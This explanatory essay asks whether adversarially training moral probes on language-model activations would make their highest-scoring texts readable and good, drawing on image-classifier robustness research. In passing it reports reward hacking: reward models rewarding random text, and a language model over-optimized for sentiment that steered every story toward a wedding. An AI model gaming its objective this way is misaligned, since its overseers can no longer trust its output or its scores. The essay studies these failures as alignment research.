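# Adversarially Trained Moral Probes: What Optimizing Against Them Can Show About the Concept They Pick Out

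## What is a moral probe, and what would adversarial training be meant to show about it?

A moral probe is a small classifier that predicts a moral label, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", from a language model's internal state as it processes text. Researchers train these probes to find out whether a model represents moral distinctions, and at which layers. Adversarial training, which comes from computer vision, trains a classifier on examples deliberately altered to fool it, so that small changes to an input no longer change its answer. When a search alters a picture to raise an adversarially trained image classifier's score for "dog", people see the picture becoming more like a dog, whereas the same search against an ordinary classifier tends to produce changes that mean nothing to a viewer.

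An adversarially trained moral probe would apply the method to descriptions of conduct instead of pictures of dogs. Nobody can tell from a list of 2,048 weights whether it represents kindness or polite wording. A text written to maximize the probe's score might be easier to judge, if a person can read it.

### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector of numbers, called its activation at that layer. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers.

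*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed fitting a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer of a model. With two labels, the probe computes a score s = w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) then turns the score into a probability. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. A probe has its own trainable weights, but training it leaves the model unchanged.

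A successful probe shows only that information about the label is present at that layer, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. In one of Alain and Bengio's tests on handwritten digits, passing the images through the layers of an untrained network with random weights reduced the probes' error from 8 to 2 percent. So the information can be present even if the network hasn't learned it and doesn't act on it.

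*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tests models on pairs of short phrases that differ in a word or two, and one of its illustrations is comforting versus mocking a crying child. As a simplified example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, one that rises when somebody in the text receives help and one that rises with the warmth of the wording. The comforting phrase gives (2, 1) and the mocking phrase gives (−1, −0.5). A probe with weights (0.8, 0.6) and b = 0 scores them 2.2 and −1.1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.90 and 0.25 that the conduct is acceptable. The weight vector is also the probe direction: moving an activation one unit along it raises the score by 1, and moving it the same distance in any other direction raises the score by less.

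Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, ran each sentence through OLMo-2 1B once, averaged the activations over its tokens, trained a linear probe on the averages and scaled the weight vector to length one. Each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers but only 64 training sentences, so many different directions would have separated the examples equally well. Reblitz-Richardson therefore retrained each probe on 200 resampled versions of the data to measure how far its direction moved.

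What a moral probe detects depends as much on its training labels as on the training method. Reblitz-Richardson's probes separate morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, so a high score indicates moral subject matter. Optimizing for a higher score could therefore lead to a description of an atrocity as easily as a description of a kindness. To be a candidate for a probe of goodness, a probe needs labels that separate good conduct from bad.

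### Input gradients and optimized inputs

Training a classifier adjusts its weights to fit the inputs, but one can also hold the weights fixed and adjust an input to raise its score for a chosen class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did this with image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They computed the input gradient, the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel, which measures how fast the score rises as each pixel brightens. Starting from a blank image, they repeatedly computed the gradient and took a small step along it, with a penalty to keep the pixel values from growing without limit. This procedure is called gradient ascent, and the image it produces is an optimized input.

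Simonyan and colleagues also pointed out that the gradient of a linear score is its weight vector, which is the same at every input. A moral probe is linear in the activation, so its gradient with respect to the activation is always its weight vector w. The text affects the probe through the model's earlier layers, so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the model's input x is J(x)ᵀw, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to x. This gradient changes from one text to the next and depends on the language model as much as on the probe. Searches over text also need a way to move from one whole token to another, because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can.

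### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier changes its answer although a person would not. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traces the problem to tiny changes adding up across many dimensions. Suppose a linear classifier takes n numbers as input and its weights have average size m. Shifting each number by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score increases the score by εmn. With 2,048 numbers, an average weight size of 0.02 and shifts of 0.05, the score rises by about 2, enough to lift the mocking phrase's score from −1.1 to above zero.

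They demonstrated this on a classifier of the same form as a linear probe that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range raised the error rate to 99 percent, although the digits were still legible. The pattern of shifts had no visible relation to 3s or 7s. Goodfellow and colleagues took such results to mean that accurate classifiers do not learn "the true underlying concepts", and compared these classifiers to a Potemkin village, a facade that looks real only from the usual viewpoint.

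Adversarial training addresses this by nesting one search inside another. For each training example, the inner search looks through a set of permitted changes, called the perturbation set, for the one that most worsens the classifier's answer. The outer search then adjusts the weights so that the classifier gives the altered example its original label. The two searches alternate until the attacks mostly stop working. Robust accuracy, the usual measure of success, is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under the worst permitted change.

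What adversarial training can show about a moral probe depends on the perturbation set, the changes to an input that the training allows. Ideally this set would contain every change that leaves a human observer's answer the same, but Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) observe in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that nobody can define that set rigorously, so researchers use all changes below a given size instead. Goodfellow and colleagues note that this procedure in effect labels new points by copying the labels of their neighbors. That is reasonable for a photograph of a dog with slightly altered pixels, but much less so for moral text, where changing a single word can turn comforting a child into mocking one. A perturbation set for moral text has to include only changes that don't affect the morality of the case, and identifying those changes already takes moral judgment.

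Hardening a probe can mean adversarially training the probe alone, the underlying language model, or both. The gradient J(x)ᵀw combines a factor from the model, J(x)ᵀ, with one from the probe, w, so these options may lead to different optimized texts.

The closest existing practice is the adversarial training of reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score a language model's responses. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found that leading reward models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. Instead of using a perturbation set, they trained a second language model to write responses that the target reward model scored high and another reward model scored low. They then added about a thousand of these responses to the training data as examples of bad responses. After two rounds,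 the attack no longer succeeded, and developers could optimize a language model against the retrained reward model for three times as many steps before the language model began to exploit flaws in the score. Because the "bad" label depends on disagreement between two reward models, a mistake that both make is likely to survive.

### What accuracy leaves open

The usual test of a probe is its accuracy on sentences held back from training, but this test can be badly misleading. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a related kind of probe to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in seven language models. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets, but none caught more than 31 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a collection they had not seen.

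Wang and colleagues then rewrote harmful requests to make them innocent while keeping their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of the rewritten requests as malicious. When the researchers rephrased the innocent requests, most of the false alarms went away. The probes had learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets and trigger words like "kill", which also appears in questions about stopping a computer program.

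A moral probe could fail in the same way. Liga and colleagues separate three properties that a typical moral prompt has at once: it concerns morality, it calls for a judgment of conduct by some norm (as questions of prudence or manners also do), and it contains the word "morally". In their tests, many supposedly moral features inside models responded mostly to the word "morally". A probe might also respond to praise or politeness, since people tend to describe good deeds warmly.

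New datasets revealed flaws in the harmfulness probes, and they could also reveal that a moral probe tracks vocabulary. But their usefulness is limited because there is no agreed set of moral truths to check a probe against, whereas nearly everyone can tell whether a picture contains a dog by looking at it. The labels come from annotators or other language models. If the annotators share a blind spot, a probe that reproduces it will pass every test they label. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay by Zack M. Davis on adversarial examples, makes the same complaint about adversarial training for human values, arguing that the method needs both correct labels and a list of permitted attacks, and that neither is available.

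Optimization provides a different kind of evidence because it seeks the highest-scoring inputs, whether or not they resemble the test data. In the toy case, suppose that every helpful act in the training set comes with warm wording. A probe with weights (0.8, 0.6) then classifies the whole set correctly. A search that can pile up compliments might reach the activation (0, 10), which scores 6 for text that is very warm but helps nobody. No sentence in the training set comes near that activation. Anyone who read the text would see at once that the probe gives flattery a high score. Davis concludes that a measure of whether an action looks good may be right almost always on natural inputs and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search.

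### Interpretable, looks good, is good

That diagnosis relied on a reader who could make sense of the optimized text. An optimized text can have three properties that are easy to confuse. It is interpretable if a reader can tell what in it raises the score. It looks good if readers judge the conduct it describes to be good. It is good if that conduct really is good, whatever the readers think. We can distinguish the last two without believing in moral facts independent of human opinion, since people's judgment on first reading often differs from their judgment after reflection.

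A very high score guarantees none of these. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images that people could not recognize but that classifiers assigned to familiar categories with 99.99 percent confidence. Viewers who were told the category could sometimes see the connection. For example, an image classified as a starfish had the blue of water and the orange of the animal, because the search needed only features that distinguish starfish from other classes. Similarly, readers who know that a passage is supposed to be morally good will probably find some goodness in it, so they should judge it without being told.

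Optimization can also produce text that is readable and pleasant but not what anyone wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems exploited their objectives, describes how a team at OpenAI accidentally optimized a language model too hard for a high positive-sentiment score. Whatever story the model received, it steered toward a wedding party, usually by a plausible transition. Paul Christiano, who led the work, suggested that a weak predictor of sentiment is more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

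It is harder to detect a text that looks good but isn't. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, doubts that a "goodness" direction inside a language model would survive strong optimization. Such a direction might, for instance, put too much weight on social consensus and too little on uncomfortable truths. Readers would have trouble noticing this error, because a text optimized for consensus would appeal to most of them. Conversely, someone who exposes a popular institution's misconduct may look disloyal while doing right. The page also warns that a model may have a concept of goodness that doesn't govern what it does. Work on probes bears on the concept, but doesn't settle whether it governs the model's behavior.

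### Two questions about hardening

The first question is whether hardening makes optimized inputs more interpretable and more recognizably good. Readers can answer it by comparing texts optimized against an ordinary probe with texts optimized against a hardened one, without knowing which is which. In vision, the corresponding property is called perceptually aligned gradients, and Ganz and colleagues concede that they assess it by looking at the images because there is no agreed numerical measure. Even a clear yes would show only that the texts are easier for readers to understand and look better to them.

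The second question is whether the hardened probe still picks out the same concept. A probe's concept here is the property shared by the inputs it scores highly, including inputs unlike its training data. "The same concept" can mean the one the ordinary probe picked out or the one the labels were meant to capture. If the ordinary probe was partly scoring flattery, a change from the concept it picked out would be welcome.

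The toy case shows how the answers can differ. If the adversary can add or remove warm wording freely but cannot alter whether anyone receives help, hardening shifts the weights on help and warmth from (0.8, 0.6) toward (1, 0), and the probe improves. If the adversary can instead change any one word, hardening pushes the weights toward (0, 1), because changing "comforting" to "mocking" removes the help but barely affects the warmth of a long passage, which is spread over dozens of words. Texts optimized against this second probe could be fluent, kindly in tone and more pleasing to readers than any optimized against the ordinary probe, even though the probe would no longer respond to whether anyone had received help.

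## What happens when image classifiers are trained against adversarial examples?

The hope that adversarial training would make a moral probe's highest-scoring texts readable comes from computer vision. Researchers there were trying to build image classifiers that attackers could not fool. Once they had some that resisted attack reasonably well, they noticed that the classifiers' input gradients looked like parts of the objects in the pictures.

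### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the two nested searches of adversarial training as a single formula. Let x be an image, y its correct label, θ the classifier's weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Let S be the perturbation set and δ a change drawn from it. Training then looks for the weights that solve

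min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the adversary's search, the outer minimum is the search for weights, and E averages the worst-case loss over the data. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the inner maximum. If training brought this average close to zero, no change in S could fool the classifier, including changes from attacks nobody has invented yet. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S.

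Mądry and colleagues let S contain every change that shifts no pixel value by more than ε, which is called an L∞ budget. Much later work instead uses an L2 budget, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This lets an adversary alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name refers to descending the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss.) For one image and an L∞ budget it goes as follows:

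1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a fixed step α, upward where the gradient is positive and downward where it is negative.
4. Set any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

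Each step computes xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. For CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the settings were ε = 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, α = 2 and seven steps. A pixel with the value 100 may therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 105 and then 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. Running this search before every weight update makes adversarial training several times slower than ordinary training.

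PGD's repeated steps matter for training. The older attack of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel once, by the full budget. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against that attack at large ε learned to handle its narrow range of examples but still failed against PGD. To check whether PGD comes near the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The searches ended far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. A much more damaging change could still exist, though a search that follows gradients would rarely find it.

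The resulting network correctly classified 87.3 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images and 45.8 percent of those images after a 20-step PGD attack altered them. The same architecture reached 95.2 percent on unaltered images with ordinary training. A network called "robust" in this literature can therefore still misclassify more than half of the images altered by an attack. Small networks could learn the task with ordinary training, but with PGD training they assigned every image to the same class. Adversarial training might also fail on a linear probe, which has far fewer parameters than these networks.

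### The discovery of recognizable gradients

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet that merged fine-grained classes into broad ones such as "dog" and "bird". They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of test images and displayed it as a picture, only rescaling it and clipping extreme values. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that a viewer would use to recognize the object.

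They then ran PGD on test images with a much larger budget than the one used in training, so that the changes would be visible. With an ordinary network, this produced a noisy version of the original picture, but with an adversarially trained network, the picture took on features of a different class and could often pass for a member of it. This was surprising because training had involved only tiny changes and only penalized the network for changing its answer in response to them. Tsipras and colleagues described the gradient experiments as "only exploratory", and their evidence consists of pictures for the reader to judge. They also credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with a similar observation on digits and characters, in networks trained with a penalty on their input gradients.

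Adversarial training made the gradients recognizable, but on the full datasets it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, and the drop grew with the size of the perturbations the adversary was allowed. With few training images it raised accuracy instead, most clearly on the digits. Moral probes often have small training sets (Reblitz-Richardson's had 64 sentences each), so adversarial training might lower their accuracy less than the full-dataset results suggest, if the perturbation set suits the task.

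In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the observation to generate images. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the training images and drew a blurry random seed from it. They then ran 60 steps of PGD to raise the classifier's confidence in the class, staying within an L2 distance of 40 from the seed. Earlier attempts to visualize a class, such as that of Simonyan and colleagues, had needed penalties or learned models of natural images to keep the result from degenerating. This method used neither and produced varied, recognizable images. The paper shows random samples instead of the best ones. The classifier used for the ImageNet images was only 45 percent accurate.

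The numerical scores were mixed. On the Inception Score, which rewards images that a separate, ordinary classifier recognizes confidently and that cover many classes, the method reached 259 on ImageNet, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. It did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues offer the explanation that the scoring network is likely to be overconfident about their images, because these are in effect adversarial examples, and adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. A language model that grades texts optimized against a moral probe might be overconfident for the same reason.

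Two smaller results in the paper are relevant to probes. Santurkar and colleagues painted features such as grass or sky into a chosen part of a picture by raising individual activations in the network's last layer before the output. A linear probe on that layer would compute a weighted sum of these activations. They also trained a robust classifier on horses and zebras with an L∞ budget. It appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, so optimizing a zebra picture toward "horse" did not produce a plausible horse.

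All of these networks had gone through min-max training, so the effect might have been a peculiarity of that procedure. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing, a different route to robustness. A smoothed classifier averages a network's scores over many noisy copies of the image:

f̂(x) = E[ f(x + noise) ], with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ

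The averaging makes it possible to prove that the classifier's answer stays the same within a certain L2 distance of an image, a guarantee that adversarial training does not give. The underlying network, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, learned from images with random noise added, without any attacks during training.

Following the smoothed classifier's gradient, estimated from 20 noisy copies at each step, produced pictures that resembled the target class when σ was 0.5 and changes were limited to 40 in L2 distance. The same search against an ordinary network did not. At σ = 0.25 the search scattered features of the class across the picture, while at σ = 1 it tended to produce one coherent object. Higher noise also makes the classifier more robust and less accurate. Even the better pictures often made no sense as a whole, and one generated "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes. Still,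 two quite different ways of making a classifier robust had both led to gradients that produce recognizable pictures.

### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robust classifiers have recognizable gradients, does a classifier with recognizable gradients become robust? Ganz and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the ordinary training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σₖ [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓfₖ(x), g(x, k) ) ]

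The training loss adds a term to cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong answers. For every class k, this term measures the angle between the gradient of the class's score fₖ and a target direction g(x, k), which should point from the image x toward images that look like class k. The constant λ sets the term's weight. Training uses no adversarial examples.

The difficulty is finding target directions without borrowing them from a robust network, which would make the test circular. Ganz and colleagues tried some crude ones, including an arrow from the current image to a single arbitrary training picture of class k. They also derived better ones from diffusion models, image generators that learn in which direction a noisy image becomes more probable. By Bayes' rule,

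∇ log p(k | x) = ∇ log p(x | k) − ∇ log p(x)

so the direction that makes an image more dog-like is the direction that makes it more probable as a picture of a dog, minus the direction that makes it more probable as a picture of anything. They first confirmed by eye that optimizing images against the new networks gave recognizable changes. Then they attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent of test images classified correctly:

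| Training | Unaltered images | L2 attack, budget 0.5 | L∞ attack, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradients toward one picture per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial training, L∞ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

Aligning the gradients raised robust accuracy against L2 attacks from zero to nearly the level of adversarial training, but it reduced ordinary accuracy more than adversarial training did. In some settings it was more robust than adversarial training. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, the diffusion-based method kept 65.96 percent accuracy under L2 attack, against 46.33 percent for the better of two adversarially trained networks. For a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the figures were 61.02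 and 42.99 percent. Raising λ made both the gradients more recognizable and the network more robust. Adding the alignment term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised its robust accuracy by 2.24 points against the kind of attack it had trained on and by 5.25 points against another kind.

These results make it hard to dismiss recognizable gradients as a visual curiosity. But in the second row of the table, most of the gain came from a direction that people would hardly find meaningful, from a ship to one arbitrary photograph of a frog. So part of the robustness may come from giving the gradients any consistent direction toward a class.

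### Testing the effect on people

In all of these studies, the researchers judged for themselves whether the pictures were recognizable. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, instead measured recognizability in 119 people recruited online. In each trial, participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose which of nine categories, such as "dog" or "insect", it belonged to. To alter pictures, the researchers used four versions of a ResNet-50, an ordinary one and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

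The experimenters altered the pictures by up to 30 in L2 distance, well beyond the limit on changes used in training any of the classifiers. Each picture is 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change of 30, spread evenly, moves each number by about 8 percent of its range. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart.

When the network trained at budget 3 guided the search away from the correct category, about 90 percent of people's answers at a distance of 30 no longer named that category. Alterations of the same size guided by the ordinary network had very little effect, and neither did random noise. In the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the error rate was 13.4 percent with noise in this range and 11.6 percent on clean pictures, a difference within the margin of error. The alterations therefore changed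 people's judgments because of their direction, not their size.

In a harder test, the search aimed at a category chosen in advance. At a distance of 30, people picked that category 60 percent of the time, compared with the 11 percent expected from guessing. When Gaziv and colleagues instead blended in real photographs of the target category up to the same distance, people's answers stayed at the baseline. So changes guided by the robust network's gradient shifted people's answers toward the target far more than equally large changes toward a real photograph did. Disruption rates were similar at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the effect didn't depend on brief exposure.

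Training with a larger attack budget did not always help. Shifting people's answers toward a target took slightly larger changes with the network trained at budget 10 than with the one trained at budget 3. The network trained at budget 1 was much less effective than either.

One variation resembles optimizing against a probe. The search moved a picture's activation toward the average activation of 60 pictures of a category outside the network's nine classes, such as koalas or octopuses, instead of raising a class score. People still tended to choose the intended category, though less often than in the main experiment.

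The forced choice among nine labels limits what the 60 percent means. A person who sees a vaguely dog-like texture has to pick a label, and "dog" fits best. When the search began from pure noise, people chose the target 70 percent of the time, a higher rate than for photographs, yet for some categories the pictures often weren't convincing. An experiment on moral texts would have the same weakness if readers could only pick "good" or "bad", so it would need another option, such as "neither" or "this makes no sense".

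### The effect in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use recognizable gradients to steer image generators toward a class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) did this with a robust classifier, and *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) still trains a classifier with PGD for this purpose. Recognizable gradients can also weaken privacy. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), the gradients of adversarially trained face recognizers trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of a face, which helps an attacker trying to reconstruct the people in the training data.

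Later work has also qualified the early results. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that the perceptual alignment of gradients rises with robustness up to a point and then declines, which fits the small disadvantage of the budget-10 network in the human experiment. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) found that, by one measure, even the most robust networks match the structure of natural images only slightly better than chance.

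The use closest to the purpose of a moral probe is counterfactual explanation, which answers questions such as what would have to change in a picture of a cat for a classifier to call it a dog. The usual method looks for an image x that minimizes

distance(x*, x) + λ · loss(f(x), y′)

where x* is the original picture and y′ the desired class. A targeted adversarial attack solves the same problem, and Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, note that standard gradient methods tend to return adversarial examples instead of explanations. Using a robust classifier for f gives readable changes, but they explain the robust classifier, which may not be the one that somebody wants to understand.

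Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, leave the ordinary classifier unchanged and use a robust network only to measure distance. Their method draws a path from the original image to an arbitrary example of the target class, passing only through images that a generator can produce. It shortens the path as measured by the robust network's activations, then moves the endpoint toward the original while the classifier still assigns it to the target class.

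On photographs of animal faces, this method changed the classifier's answer 95 percent of the time, compared with 92 to 98 percent for four older methods. The methods differed more on "semantic margin", a measure of whether a picture has landed among real examples of the target class, which averaged 0.74 for the new method and between −0.48 and 0.05 for the others. That measure and several others in the comparison rely on robust activations, which gives the new method an advantage. But the new method also had the lowest (best) score on the standard Fréchet distance, 8.3 against 12.7 for the nearest competitor.

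The older methods also searched through a generator's images, and many of their results looked natural but showed no convincing change of class. Restricting the search to realistic images did not prevent adversarial examples. A fluency constraint, which keeps optimized text probable under a language model, could similarly produce fluent prose that raises a moral probe's score for no reason a reader could find.

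Other methods don't use a robust network. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) restrict an ordinary classifier's adversarial gradient to the regions that matter for its decision, then use a diffusion model to make the change realistic. This can produce readable pictures, but some of what a viewer recognizes comes from the diffusion model rather than the classifier.

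## Why do robust image classifiers have recognizable gradients?

Adversarial training does not specify what a network's gradients should look like, so it is not obvious why they trace the outline of a dog in a photo of one. Researchers have looked for explanations in the patterns that ordinary networks learn but robust ones don't, and in the geometry of realistic images.

### Non-robust features

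Goodfellow and colleagues took adversarial examples to mean that accurate classifiers miss the true concepts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed instead that the classifiers pick up real regularities that people cannot see.

They count as a feature any function f that turns an image into a number, and they write the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this still holds after the worst change in the perturbation set S:

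useful: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on natural images, but an adversary can make it indicate the wrong label. As a simplified example, suppose a classifier separates dogs (+1) from cats (−1) using two measurements. The first averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second predicts the label better, because dogs average two standard deviations above zero on it and only one on the first. But an adversary who can shift either measurement by 0.4 can lower the dogs' average to −0.2 on the second and only to 0.6 on the first. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on natural images, so it favors the second measurement.

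If real datasets contain such features, a network should be able to learn from them alone. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues chose a random target class for each training picture, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They ran a small adversarial attack on the picture until an ordinary network classified it as the target class, then gave it that label. To a person, the resulting pictures look unaltered and wrongly labelled. A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3 percent of the normal CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95.3 percent for normal training and 10 percent for guessing. On the simplified ImageNet, the result was 87.9 percent, compared with 96.6 percent for normal training.

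In a harder version, all pictures of one class received the same wrong label, so every dog might be labeled a cat. A network that relied on visible features would learn to call dogs cats and would fail on the normal test. The new network still scored 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 percent on the simplified ImageNet. This version also helps answer an objection from Gabriel Goh, who showed that the attack can leak a little of the target's visible appearance into the picture. This leakage explains a small part of the accuracy when targets are random. With fixed targets, relying on visible features would mostly lead to the wrong answer.

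Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training pictures. For each one, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until a robust network's last-layer activations matched its activations for the training picture. Ordinary training on these reconstructions, without any attacks, produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they used an ordinary network to build the reconstructions, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. Much of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data, and changing the training pictures can reduce it.

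*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical scans. But a feature that is useful on average can still be unhelpful on some images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which non-robust features mislead ordinary networks and robust networks do better. Not all adversarial examples exploit non-robust features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't, and a network trained on them learns nothing that carries over to normal images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a measure to tell the two kinds apart in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*.

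*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a rival reading of the relabelling experiment. It starts from the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, so that activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can then activate many unrelated features a little, and their overlaps add up to a large false signal. On this view, a new network can learn from the relabelled pictures because the attacks contain mixtures of useful features.

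Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. Adversarial training reduced the number of features the networks stored per dimension, and features overlapped about twice as much in ordinary networks as in robust ones. Their evidence for ResNet-18, a real image classifier, was only indirect. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a few features at a time, reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines the two views, arguing that adversarial training drops non-robust features because attacks on them raise the loss and because these features interfere more with others.

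If ordinary networks rely on patterns that people cannot see, an unreadable gradient may still accurately show what the network relies on. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such networks cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people. Similarly, gibberish that maximizes an ordinary moral probe's score might correctly show what the probe responds to.

### What robust training does to a linear gradient

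Ilyas and colleagues worked out the effect on gradients for a simple case, in which the measurements are normally distributed with mean μ for one class, mean −μ for the other, and the same covariance matrix Σ for both. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so its gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ at every input. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to measurements that vary less. In the example of dogs and cats, μ is (1, 0.2) and the variances are 1 and 0.01, so the gradient points along (1, 20). This direction is 76 degrees from the line between the average cat and the average dog.

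Adversarial training with an L2 budget learns the same means but replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the gradient becomes about (0.84, 1.46) and the angle shrinks to 49 degrees. The robust classifier gives up some accuracy, and its gradient points more nearly from cats toward dogs. The general theorem is weaker than the example. It compares the largest angle that any choice of μ can produce, and that angle is smaller for the robust classifier.

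This explains why giving up non-robust features could turn a gradient toward the other class. It doesn't explain why the gradients of robust networks contain edges and ears, since the average of many dog photographs is a blur. To explain those details, we have to consider which changes to a picture are realistic.

### On and off the data manifold

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and almost any random choice of them looks like static. Researchers model realistic pictures as lying on a curved surface, called the data manifold, whose dimension k is much smaller than the dimension d of the space of all possible pictures (here 3,072). The directions along the surface at a picture x form its tangent space. A small step in one of these directions might turn an animal's head or dim the light, while a step at right angles to the surface adds something that photographs don't contain,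 such as speckle. A matrix Pₓ projects the gradient onto the tangent space, which gives its on-manifold part, Pₓ∇f(x), and the remainder is the off-manifold part.

The training pictures all lie on the manifold, so ordinary training does little to control how a network responds off it. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) argues that the smallest off-manifold change that fools a classifier can become arbitrarily small as the gap between d and k grows.

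Kim, Seo and Jeon gave an early version of the manifold explanation in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019). They trained an image generator on each of three datasets and passed adversarial examples through its encoder and decoder to get a nearby realistic picture. The distance between an adversarial example and this picture estimates how far the example lies from the manifold. Adversarial examples for robust networks lay closer to the manifold than those for ordinary networks, and stronger attacks during training brought them closer still. Kim and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary network's decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data vary little, as in the example of dogs and cats, and that adversarial training removes the tilt.

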